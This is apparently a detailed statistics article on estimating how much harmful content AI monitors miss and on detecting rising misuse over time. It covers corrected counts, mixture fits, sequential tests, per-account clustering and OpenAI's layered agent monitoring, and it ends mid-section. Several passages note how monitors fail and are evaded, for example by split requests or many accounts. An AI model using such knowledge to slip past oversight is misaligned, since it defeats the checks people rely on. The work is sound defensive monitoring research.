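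Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate:

(variance of flagged share + e² × variance of true-positive rate + (1 − e)² × variance of false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)²

If the team estimates the true-positive rate from 100 harmful examples and the false-positive rate from those 100,000 benign ones, the estimate of 200 has a typical error of about 212. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone would cause an error of 200, compared with 66 from chance variation in the batch and 20 from uncertainty in the true-positive rate. So when harm is rare, adding benign examples improves the estimate much more than adding harmful ones, provided the harmful examples are realistic.

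The formula can also give a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero. This is sensible for a single report but biases an average upward. If a team did this every month and averaged the results, it would report about 25 harmful transcripts per million when there were none, even if it knew the false-positive rate exactly. The team should include the original negative values in the average.

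### Fitting the mixture

The analyst can instead use all the grades and find the harmful share that makes the whole batch most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate), as IceCube's astronomers do. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) shows that the likelihood has a single peak, so there is only one best estimate. The estimate is zero unless the likelihood ratio L averages more than 1 over the batch. In the running example, L averages about 1.10, so the estimate is above zero.

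A common way to find the peak is the expectation-maximisation (EM) method of Saerens and co-authors. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, write out the steps, which amount to this:

1. guess the harmful share e;
2. use the guess to calculate each transcript's probability of being harmful, e × L / (e × L + 1 − e);
3. average those probabilities over the batch to get a new guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

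If the starting guess is 1,000 harmful transcripts, a transcript scored D has a 67% chance of being harmful, one scored C has a 25% chance, and one scored B has a 3% chance. The average chance across all transcripts implies that 827 are harmful. Repeating the calculation from 827 gives 704, and after dozens more rounds the estimate settles at 200.

Counting and fitting are more closely related than they look. Castaño and colleagues prove that adjusted count is the same as matching a mixture to a histogram with two bins, one on each side of the threshold. Using more bins adds information, but it also adds benign rates that the analyst can get wrong. For the running example, in harmful transcripts per million:

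| Estimate based on | Typical error from chance | Error if benign B, C and D rates are all 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| Count of Bs, Cs and Ds | 133 | 1,400 |
| Count of Cs and Ds | 66 | 200 |
| Count of Ds | 59 | 50 |
| Average of the calibrated probabilities | 130 | 1,400 |
| Mixture fit | 51 | 160 to 210 |
| Mixture fit with a common drift factor | 54 | None |

As in detection, using every grade gives the smallest random error. But the mixture fit, which uses every grade, suffers much more from wrong benign rates than the count of Ds does, unless the rates for the different grades drift together and the analyst fits a common factor. Averaging the calibrated probabilities does badly because calibrating on data in which half the events are harmful makes a B count nearly as much as a D.

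The mixture fit also needs accurate likelihood ratios. If the weights are wrong, simulating clean batches can correct a test's cutoff but not the estimated number of harmful transcripts. With the earlier ratios from Platt scaling, the fit would produce an estimate of roughly 1,500 harmful transcripts in a clean batch.

### What both methods assume

Both methods assume that the distribution of scores within each class, benign or harmful, is the same in the batch as in the labelled data. Only the proportion of harmful transcripts may change. Statisticians call this prior probability shift. Igiraneza and colleagues point out that the transcripts themselves can change as long as the distribution of the monitor's scores for each class does not.

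According to Castaño and colleagues, the assumption suits problems in which the class causes the features. For example, a disease causes symptoms, and an outbreak changes how many people are ill without changing the symptoms. The assumption fits misuse less well, because people who want to avoid detection can change what harm looks like.

A safeguard can also make the assumption false. Suppose a new one stops all the harmful transcripts that would have got a C or a D, and none of the others. Half of the 200 harmful transcripts remain, 60 Bs and 40 As. The corrected count of Cs and Ds would fall to about zero, and the mixture fit would give an estimate of about 3. The team would conclude that it had almost eliminated the harm, even though the safeguard had stopped only the half that the monitor was good at finding.

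The lower bounds from conformal outlier counting avoid this assumption about harmful scores, but they don't provide an estimate of the total.

### Why a better monitor gives a better estimate

It is tempting to think that a mediocre monitor is good enough for estimating a total, because its mistakes can cancel out. Tasche shows what a mediocre monitor costs, for the case where the analyst knows both score distributions exactly. In a large batch, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is

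e² × (1 − e)² / (N × variance of the probability of harm given the score)

No unbiased estimate can have a lower variance than this. The last term is large when the monitor separates transcripts into some that are probably harmful and many that almost certainly aren't. It is zero if every transcript gets the same probability.

This links the estimate to the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a classifier's probabilities are. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a benign one. For correct probabilities, it equals

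e × (1 − e) − variance of the probability of harm given the score

A lower Brier score on the batch therefore makes the estimate more precise. In the running example, a useless monitor that gave every transcript a 0.02% chance of harm would score 0.000200. The actual monitor scores 0.000184, and that tiny improvement brings the typical error down to 51. Halving the error would require an improvement four times as large, to about 0.000138.

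Tasche also calculates the effect for 100 examples, 20 of them positive on average, with normally distributed scores. The estimate's standard deviation is 10.2 percentage points for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.76 and 5.7 points for one with an AUROC of 0.92. Even with a nearly perfect classifier, the standard deviation is about 4 points, because the number of positives in the sample varies by chance.

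A team can't calculate the Brier score on an unlabelled batch, so it has to use labelled data with a different share of harmful events. Tasche proves that the better of two monitors on labelled data is also better on the batch if its true-positive rate is at least as high as the other's at every false-positive rate. But the size of the improvement can look very different on the two datasets. If the running example's monitor merged its Cs and Ds into one grade, its Brier score on data where half the events are harmful would change by less than one part in 100,000, but the typical error of the mixture fit would rise from 51 to 65.

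### How the methods compare in tests

Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, ran the largest comparison, with 24 methods on 40 data sets. They varied the share of positives in the training data from 5% to 90% and in the test data from 0% to 90%, and drew ten samples for each combination. Most methods that needed a classifier used the same kind, logistic regression. For problems with two classes, the average errors in the estimated share included:

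| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Median Sweep: correct the count at many thresholds and take the median | 4.4 |
| Forman's mixture model: match cumulative score distributions | 4.5 |
| Corrected count at the threshold with the largest gap between the true- and false-positive rates | 4.9 |
| HDy: match histograms of scores | 5.4 |
| EM | 6.7 |
| Corrected count at the classifier's default threshold | 16.2 |
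| Uncorrected count | 26.5 |

No method was best on every data set, and the top performers included both threshold methods and mixture methods. How an analyst chose the threshold mattered more than whether they used one. The default threshold did badly because the true-positive and false-positive rates can be almost equal at that threshold, and the correction divides by the difference between them.

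The table may understate how well EM can perform. Schumacher and colleagues also tested the methods on product reviews from a public competition, where they could tune each method on 1,000 sets of reviews with known shares. EM had been mediocre with its default settings, but after tuning it was among the best when there were two classes. They think this is because EM depends heavily on well-calibrated probabilities, which fits the earlier example of the effect of wrong ratios.

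The best threshold rules in this comparison would be poor choices for rare harm. In the running example, the gap between the true- and false-positive rates is 79 points for counts of Bs, Cs and Ds, 50 points for Cs and Ds, and 20 points for Ds alone. The largest-gap rule would choose the lowest threshold, which has the largest errors of the three. Median Sweep ignores thresholds with a gap below 25 points, so it would discard the count of Ds alone, which is the best of the three. These rules suit problems where positives are common and the false-positive rate matters little.

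Schumacher and colleagues also found that tuning a classifier for accuracy rarely improved the estimates for two classes. This seems to contradict Tasche, perhaps partly because accuracy only measures which side of a threshold each example falls on, while Tasche's result concerns the probabilities. Igiraneza and colleagues found that better classifiers helped. With 1,000 labelled examples and batches of 100, their 50% intervals for the share were about 13 points wide for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.76 and 5 points for one with an AUROC of 0.96.

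Those intervals came from a new method, Precise Quantifier, which fits the mixture while treating both score distributions as uncertain. It sorts the labelled examples into four equal-sized bins and estimates the share of each class in each bin together with the harmful share of the batch. Its intervals were usually narrower than those of the other reliable methods, and they contained the true share at least as often as they should have. EM's intervals were sometimes as narrow, but they missed the true share too often in larger batches, probably because Igiraneza and colleagues calibrated EM's probabilities only once, so the intervals left out the uncertainty in the calibration.

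Using more than four bins did not help, and with few labelled examples it sometimes made the intervals unreliable. But when harm is rare, equal-sized bins are too coarse at the highest scores. If half the labelled examples were harmful, the top quarter in the running example would contain nearly all the Cs and Ds, and merging Cs with Ds raised the typical error from 51 to 65.

None of these tests came close to the base rates that monitoring teams face. The lowest share above zero was 1% in both studies, which is 50 times the share in the running example. A 10% error in the false-positive rate would shift the corrected count of Cs and Ds by about 2% if 10,000 transcripts in a million were harmful, but by 100% if only 200 were. Even on a data set of 45,222 records where the methods did well, Forman's mixture model had an average error of about 0.65 percentage points, equivalent to 6,500 transcripts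 in a million. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence about which method is best for rare harm, and the calculations above are a better guide.

### Reading a sample chosen by score

A team can avoid most of these assumptions by having people read some of the transcripts, but it is hard to find enough harmful ones to count. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain two harmful ones on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none.

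A team can use the scores to choose which transcripts people read. Suppose reviewers read all 1,100 Cs and Ds and a random 1,000 of the 10,060 Bs. They would find the 100 harmful Cs and Ds and about six harmful Bs. Each B they read represents about ten, so they would estimate about 60 harmful Bs in total. The team wouldn't need to know the monitor's true-positive or false-positive rate.

The number of harmful As is the hardest to estimate. If reviewers also read 1,000 of the 988,840 As, they would probably find no harm, but by the rule of three there could still be almost 3,000 harmful As. If they found one, it would represent 989 transcripts and dominate the estimate.

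Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used a version of this method every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues describe how the company measures the share of views that go to content that violates a policy. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

number of views × (risk score^γ + a small constant)

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection. After labelling the sample, Pinterest divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, which corrects for selecting risky items more often. An inaccurate risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. With γ set to 1, samples for three policies contained 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

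Favoring high scores too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, although a fifth of the sampled items were violations. At that setting, a few low-scoring items with very large weights determined the estimate, as the single harmful A did above.

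They also made the risk score much worse at separating violations from other content. The interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

### When the reader also makes mistakes

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, and people check some of its labels. False positives are therefore a problem here too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. With the same error rate and the running example's base rate of 0.02%, there would be at least five false violations for every real one.

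Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labeller's bias gets close to the smallest change the team wants to detect. It estimates the error rates from a sample drawn with the same probabilities as the main one, because popular or risky items may be harder to label. If the figure jumps, experts review the positive items that affect it most before the company accepts the change. A monitoring team could have people check every positive label, which would remove the false positives without the need to estimate their rate.

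Other methods make better use of the human labels than the Rogan-Gladen correction. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider a language model judge that labels a whole data set and people who label a random part of it. Prediction-powered inference takes the share of items the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled part. A more efficient estimator uses the human labels to estimate what share of flagged items and what share of unflagged items are truly positive, then applies these shares to the flagged and unflagged items in the whole data set.

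Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels in large samples, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood share the lowest variance. Prediction-powered inference has the next lowest, and Rogan-Gladen has the highest. Rogan-Gladen uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of positives directly.

They tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. There were 414 to 494 votes per pair, but the estimators could use only a tenth of them, plus verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the efficient methods and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen. Uncorrected verdicts did worst, because in some cases their intervals never contained the true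 value.

This evidence comes from preferences that were split almost evenly, and the simulations in the same paper go no lower than 10%. For rare harm, a random sample of human labels gains very little from a monitor. With 100,000 random labels in the running example, the human labels alone would give a typical error of about 45 harmful transcripts per million, and the efficient estimator would reduce this only to about 43. (Its variance is roughly the Brier score divided by the number of labels, and the monitor barely improves the Brier score.)

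Choosing which transcripts to read makes a much bigger difference. If reviewers used the same 100,000 labels on every B, C and D and a random sample of As, the typical error would be about 25. That is half the error of the mixture fit, and this approach doesn't require knowing how either class scores. But few teams can read 100,000 transcripts, and the reviewers would have to be almost perfect. If they wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 benign transcripts as harmful, a random sample would give an estimate 100 per million too high.

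### When the judge flags nothing

Every correction that relies only on flags fails when nothing is flagged. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an automated check meant to catch mistakes by an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less for this batch, whatever the error rates. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the flag rate, but it can't bound the defect rate, because the check caught none of 23 known defects and its true-positive rate could therefore be zero.

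The language model judge's notes had often mentioned the problems. In a related set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes led to a failing verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that the final verdict didn't use the judge's quality scores or notes. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A more sophisticated estimate based on the final verdicts would have been useless, but one based on the judge's notes might have worked. The team could have discovered the flaw by testing whether the check flagged any of a few conversations with known defects.

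## Watching a stream, and events that come in groups

The tests so far apply to one batch, but a monitoring team gets a new batch every week. If the team runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no harmful events is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

The simplest fix is a stricter weekly test. In the running example, a cutoff of 133 Ds gives a false alarm in about 1 clean week in 1,000, or about a 5% chance per year. But each test uses only that week's data. Suppose each batch of a million covers one week, and a new source of misuse adds 50 harmful transcripts a week. That means 10 extra Ds a week, and only about 2% of such weeks would reach 133, so the average wait for an alarm would be about 55 weeks. Yet over 16 weeks there would be 160 extra Ds, which is 4.0 times the total's standard deviation of 40. Sequential tests carry this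 evidence forward from week to week.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test. Each week, the analyst calculates how many times more probable that week's data are if there are 50 harmful transcripts a week than if there are none, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The analyst raises an alarm if the total rises above an upper cutoff, declares the stream clean if it falls below a lower cutoff, and otherwise continues the test for another week.

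For a false-alarm probability α and a miss probability β, the cutoffs are approximately

upper = log((1 − β)/α) and lower = log(β/(1 − α))

With α at 5% and β at 10%, these are 2.9 and −2.3.

The count version uses only the number of Ds. Because the harm would raise the expected count from 100 to 110, each week adds

(number of Ds) × log(1.1) − 10

A week with 100 Ds lowers the total by 0.47, and a week with 110 raises it by 0.48. The likelihood version instead adds the week's mixture statistic, which raises the total by about 0.62 in an average harmful week. If harm is present from the start, the count version takes about six weeks on average and the likelihood version about five. A count over a fixed period would need about nine weeks for the same error rates.

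Wald's test is difficult to use for monitoring because it assumes that harm either was present from the start or will never occur. If an analyst ignored the lower cutoff and kept adding to the total, it would be about −24 after a year without misuse. If misuse then began, the total would take more than another year to reach the upper cutoff.

### CUSUM

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, fixes this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so good weeks can't hide later harm. In the count version, the analyst adds the number of Ds minus 105 each week. The 105 is 10/log(1.1), so this is Wald's count version on a different scale. The likelihood version adds the weekly mixture statistic instead.

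A CUSUM left running will eventually give a false alarm, so its guarantee concerns the average time until that happens, called the average run length. An average of 1,000 weeks means about a 5% chance of a false alarm in any one year. The count version achieves this with a cutoff of about 52. With every method set to that average, the approximate waits are:

| Method | Weeks to detect 50 harmful transcripts a week | Weeks to detect 200 a week |
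|---|---|---|
| Separate weekly counts of Ds | 55 | 1.4 |
| CUSUM of Ds | 11 | 2.1 |
| CUSUM of the mixture statistic | 9 | 1.8 |

Carrying evidence forward from week to week matters much more here than weighing it, but carrying it forward helps only with slow, persistent harm. The separate weekly count detects a sudden burst slightly sooner, because this CUSUM's settings suit a smaller increase.

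Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a cutoff that requires no simulation. They write the CUSUM as a product instead of a sum:

new value = this week's likelihood ratio × (the larger of the old value and 1)

The CUSUM's value is never more than the sum of the likelihood ratios that start in each week so far and run to the present. In clean traffic each of those ratios averages at most 1, so the CUSUM's average value when it stops can't exceed the average number of weeks it has run. If the analyst stops only when the value reaches 1,000, the average run length must be at least 1,000 weeks. This guarantee is cautious for a CUSUM, because in the running example the true average run length would be over 6,000 weeks, and detecting the 50 weekly transcripts would take about 15 weeks instead of 11. Shin and colleagues suggest the closely related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which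 replaces "the larger of the old value and 1" with "the old value plus 1". With the same cutoff it never alarms later than the CUSUM, and the guarantee still holds.

### E-processes

Some teams may want to limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, which they can do with an e-process. This is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 on clean data, under any rule for when to stop. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) compares it to the wealth of a gambler in an unfavourable game. If the gambler starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as extending Markov's inequality to all times at once.

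The running likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process. In the count version, the analyst starts at 1 and multiplies each week by 1.1^(number of Ds) × e^(−10), where e is about 2.718. A week with 100 Ds multiplies the value by 0.63, and one with 120 Ds multiplies it by 4.2. In the likelihood version, the analyst multiplies by the week's mixture likelihood ratio instead. In both versions, the analyst can check the value as often as they like and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Clipped versions, such as Saha and Ramdas's robust test, work the same way.

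The cutoff of 20 is somewhat cautious because the value usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. With weekly counts, the true chance of a false alarm is about 3%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* shows that a team watching for a limited period can sometimes calculate a lower cutoff with the same error level, which gives the test more power.

A single e-process also loses value during clean weeks, as Wald's total does. Shin and colleagues point out that the analyst can start a new one each week, giving each a share of the initial $1. This keeps the lifetime guarantee, but later starts get smaller shares, so detection gets slower the longer the stream has been clean. For example, week j could get a share of 1/(j × (j + 1)). If the 50 weekly transcripts began after a clean year, the count version would detect them within about 24 weeks on average, compared with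 about 58 for a single e-process and 11 for the CUSUM, which has no lifetime guarantee.

### When the benign rate is wrong

These guarantees assume that the analyst knows how many Ds a clean week contains. An error in that number does more damage in a sequential test, because the same error enters the total every week. Suppose the team assumes 100 Ds:

| True average in a clean week | Weeks to a false alarm, separate weekly counts | Weeks to a false alarm, CUSUM of Ds |
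|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 103 | 390 | 100 |
| 105 | 210 | 40 |
| 110 | 55 | 11 |

The error is typically 10 with a calibration sample of a million and 3 with a sample of ten million. Even with the larger sample, the time between false alarms could therefore be a tenth of what the team intended. The e-process guarantee also fails when the rates are estimated, because the value no longer averages at most 1 on clean data.

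*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) found that calibration error substantially affected a CUSUM for bell-curve data even with 1,000 calibration observations. As with conformal p-values, a cutoff that is right on average over many calibration samples can be wrong for the team's own sample, so the paper uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how far off the calibration could be. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) instead uses resampling to set cutoffs without assuming a bell curve. These cutoffs depend on how long ago the CUSUM was last at zero. Resampling can't reveal drift because it only reuses the calibration data.

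Vaccine safety teams have dealt with both problems. They use MaxSPRT, a version of Wald's test that uses whatever size of increase fits the data best instead of fixing it in advance. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes a monthly version for 15 health outcomes in children, with expected rates from historical records. The paper presents it as a rapid screening method because the comparison only partly controls for other differences between the groups.

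*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* warns against treating a historical rate as exact. A conditional version of MaxSPRT, described in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, compares the historical and new events directly, much as the Li-Ma formula does for a single batch. It still assumes that the two periods have the same underlying rate if nothing is wrong. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a case where that assumption failed. Developers of a US system tried weekly sequential tests on old data about two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine seemed to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what they expected from earlier studies. They found strong trends in the recorded seizure rates, which probably came from better data collection.

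A team that can't rule out such trends can define "clean" more broadly. Shin and colleagues did this when they tested whether a basketball team had improved. They assumed that its average points difference had been at most −1, but not that it had been constant. A monitoring team could define a clean week as one with an expected count of *at most* 110 Ds. The e-process guarantee then holds for any pattern of weekly averages up to 110. But the team could not detect harm that raised the average from 100 to 110, however long it waited.

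### Adding a few human labels

Another way to avoid relying on old benign scores is to have people continually label a few new examples. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply prediction-powered inference to a stream. At each step, their method uses one human-labelled example to correct for errors in a second model's labels for 15 others. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the monitored model's average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error rate plus a tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds however long the method runs, even if the second model is inaccurate.

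In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average error passed the allowed limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the human labels raised one at about step 530. In a second test, with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800. A method that used no human labels raised no alarm during that test.

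Cutting 30 steps from a delay of 250 is useful but modest. Better labelling models helped more. In the question-answering test, when the method also adjusted how much it relied on the unlabelled data, the average alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and 509 with a small Qwen model.

This approach suits common errors better than rare harm. If people labeled one randomly chosen transcript per step and 0.02% of transcripts were harmful, they would see a harmful one about once every 5,000 steps. The tolerated error rates are also much higher than 0.02%. In an example from MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a tutorial for an open-source version of the labels-only method, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the error rate exceeds 13%.

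### Pooling scores within one output

A monitor can also score a single output several times, such as after every turn of a conversation. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sequential test. It estimates how many times more probable the whole series of scores is for a failed output than for a successful one. If these ratios were exact, they would form an e-process, and a cutoff of 1/α would limit the probability of a false alarm to α.

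The ratios are estimates, so the guarantee can fail. On one question-answering data set, a cutoff based on Ville's inequality had a false-alarm rate of 41% when the target was 40%. Sadhuka and colleagues instead took the highest value reached by each successful output in a separate calibration set and used those values to set the cutoff. This lowered the false-alarm rate to 31%, but also lowered the share of failures caught from 84% to 78%.

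Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simpler method, the CRC Monitor (for conformal risk control). It stops an output the first time any score crosses a single threshold. With n safe calibration outputs, they choose the threshold that flags the most while keeping

(number of safe outputs flagged + 1) / (n + 1)

at or below the target. With 99 safe outputs and a 5% target, for example, the threshold can flag at most four of them.

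The simple threshold nearly matched e-valuator in most tests. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives these figures for a 20% false-alarm target:

| Test | Failures caught, CRC Monitor | Failures caught, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| Maths by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
| Maths by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful text (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% |

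The threshold also tended to raise its alarms earlier. In the red-teaming conversations, its alarms came 26% of the way through on average, compared with 55% for e-valuator. But the threshold missed many more harmful conversations there, so combining the scores can matter when the monitor is weak.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from combining scores. On the same question-answering data set, a calibrated threshold on the latest score caught only 36% of failures. But its false-alarm rate was 12%, far below the 40% allowed, so the threshold may have been too strict. This could happen if many outputs had the same score, since a threshold can't separate them.

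These results don't mean that a single threshold is nearly as good as pooling across a batch. Within one output, all the scores concern the same event, and the verdict applies to that output. In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor also reads everything so far before giving each score, so the latest score combines much of the earlier evidence. In a batch, each score comes from a different transcript, and nearly all the transcripts are benign. No single score can reflect an excess spread over a million transcripts.

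Either method needs to be calibrated on whole outputs. Gao calculates that if each score has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% for an output with five scores, 40% for one with ten and 64% for one with 20. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate per output is at most 5%, a team needs at least 59 independent safe cases, however many scores each contains. In one of Gao's tests, the test data had 2,237 scored actions, but there were only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few to set any threshold.

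An alarm can also come too early. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* counts a flag as timely only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that carries out the attacker's goal. For attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, the median window was ten messages long. All the monitors were poor at locating the harm in these attacks, though some were good at telling harmful transcripts from benign ones.

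### When flags come in clusters

The batch tests have assumed that transcripts are independent, but transcripts from one account tend to resemble each other. Suppose every account contributes k transcripts, and the correlation between any two flags from the same account is ρ. If one flag has variance v, the k individual variances add up to k × v. The k × (k − 1) ordered pairs add another k × (k − 1) × ρ × v. The variance of the total is therefore larger than under independence by a factor of

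1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With 50 transcripts per account and a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 5.9, so the standard deviation grows about 2.4 times. The count of Ds in a clean batch typically varies by 24 instead of 10, and the signal from 200 harmful transcripts falls from 4.0 to about 1.6. The cutoff of 118 Ds, chosen to give a false alarm on 4% of clean batches, would give one on more than 20%.

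Even a correlation of 0.1 means a lot of clustering when a grade is rare. If one of an account's 50 transcripts gets a D, about five of the other 49 will too, on average. A security tester's account might show this pattern. The same formula applies to weighing, with ρ as the correlation between the weights of two transcripts from one account. If Bs cluster more than Ds, perhaps because novelists write many similar scenes, clustering hurts weighing more than counting.

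To measure the real variation, the analyst can resample whole accounts instead of individual transcripts. Alternatively, the analyst can count the accounts with at least one D, so that a tester with 30 Ds counts only once. This also discards the extra evidence from a harmful account with 30 Ds.

### Counting per account

Clustering makes a batch total less reliable, but it can make harm much easier to find. Suppose the million transcripts come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 transcripts each, and four of those accounts produced all 200 harmful transcripts. Each of the four has 50 harmful transcripts and so about 10 harmful Ds, while an ordinary account has 0.1 Ds on average. Counting Ds per account is enough to detect the harm, and it also shows the team which accounts to investigate.

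The team has to correct for testing 1,000 accounts. The standard correction, called Bonferroni, allows each account a thousandth of the total false-alarm probability. If benign Ds are independent, the chances are:

| Ds in one account | Chance for one benign account | Expected false alarms among 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 in 6,500 | 0.15 |
| 4 or more | 1 in 260,000 | 0.004 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 13 million | 0.00008 |

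Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the batch to at most 1 in 1,000 requires a cutoff of five Ds, which each harmful account reaches about 98% of the time. The correction requires few extra Ds because each one makes a false alarm roughly 50 times less likely. Even testing every account every week for a year, or 52,000 tests, would produce about 0.004 false alarms on average at this cutoff.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. With a 5% limit on the expected share of false positives among flagged accounts, it flags the j accounts with the smallest p-values if the jth smallest is at most j × 5%/1,000. If four accounts each have at least three Ds, it flags all four, whereas Bonferroni at the 5% level requires four Ds in each. The less strict procedure is reasonable when a false alarm only means reading a few transcripts.

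Per-account counts stop working if the harm is spread thinly. With each test limited to a false alarm on 1 clean batch in 1,000, the chances of detecting 200 harmful transcripts are:

| Harmful transcripts come from | Any account with 5 or more Ds | At least 14 accounts with 2 or more Ds | At least 133 Ds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 accounts, 50 each | Nearly 100% | 2% | 73% |
| 40 accounts, 5 each | 5% | 80% | 73% |
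| 200 accounts, 1 each | Less than 0.1% | 4% | 73% |

The middle test is a threshold count that counts accounts instead of transcripts, and a team could use higher criticism to scan several thresholds. Someone can evade a per-account test by opening many accounts, so it makes sense to run the total count too and split the false-alarm allowance between the two tests.

Weighting can help with accounts that have only a few harmful transcripts, but the weights should differ from those for the whole batch. In an account where 5% of transcripts are harmful, the mixture statistic uses e = 0.05 instead of 0.0002. A D is then worth only about 1.6 Cs or five Bs, because even one D is strong evidence against the account.

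The main weakness of all these per-account tests is that they assume every benign account has the same rate of Ds. A legitimate security tester could easily have ten. The team can avoid this assumption by comparing each account with a calibration set of benign accounts, but then a strict correction for the number of accounts tested requires a huge set. Bonferroni at the 5% level allows each of the 1,000 accounts a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000. Certifying such a threshold would take about 60,000 benign accounts, by the same rule that gave Gao 59 cases for a 5% rate. A team without that many can use the counts to decide which accounts to read first, then separate the testers from the attackers by reading them.

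## What AI developers do with monitor scores

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published outlines of how they monitor their own systems. Both use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks a lot of traffic, one that needs more checks whatever the first one flags, and people read the little that remains.

A cascade produces a list of transcripts to read. Working out how much harm the traffic contains takes further calculation, and the published figures are enough to do some of it.

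### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI described its current system in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the first layer uses activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as many cases as possible, accepting some false alarms. In the second layer, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. The fourth layer, which covers sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news article *OpenAI*.

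Each layer makes a yes-or-no decision about one case at a time, so the system is a series of thresholds. Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer: reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, and internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

An earlier version of the system, which OpenAI described in March 2026, raised the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts about internal coding agents mentioned above. That was about seven a day over five months, few enough for people to read them all. A team could also run a threshold count on these alerts. They averaged 200 a month, and chance alone would typically move the monthly total by about 14, so a month with 245 would be surprising. But many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, which probably happened in bursts, so the real variation is likely to be larger.

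### What a random 5% can show

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. The sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss.

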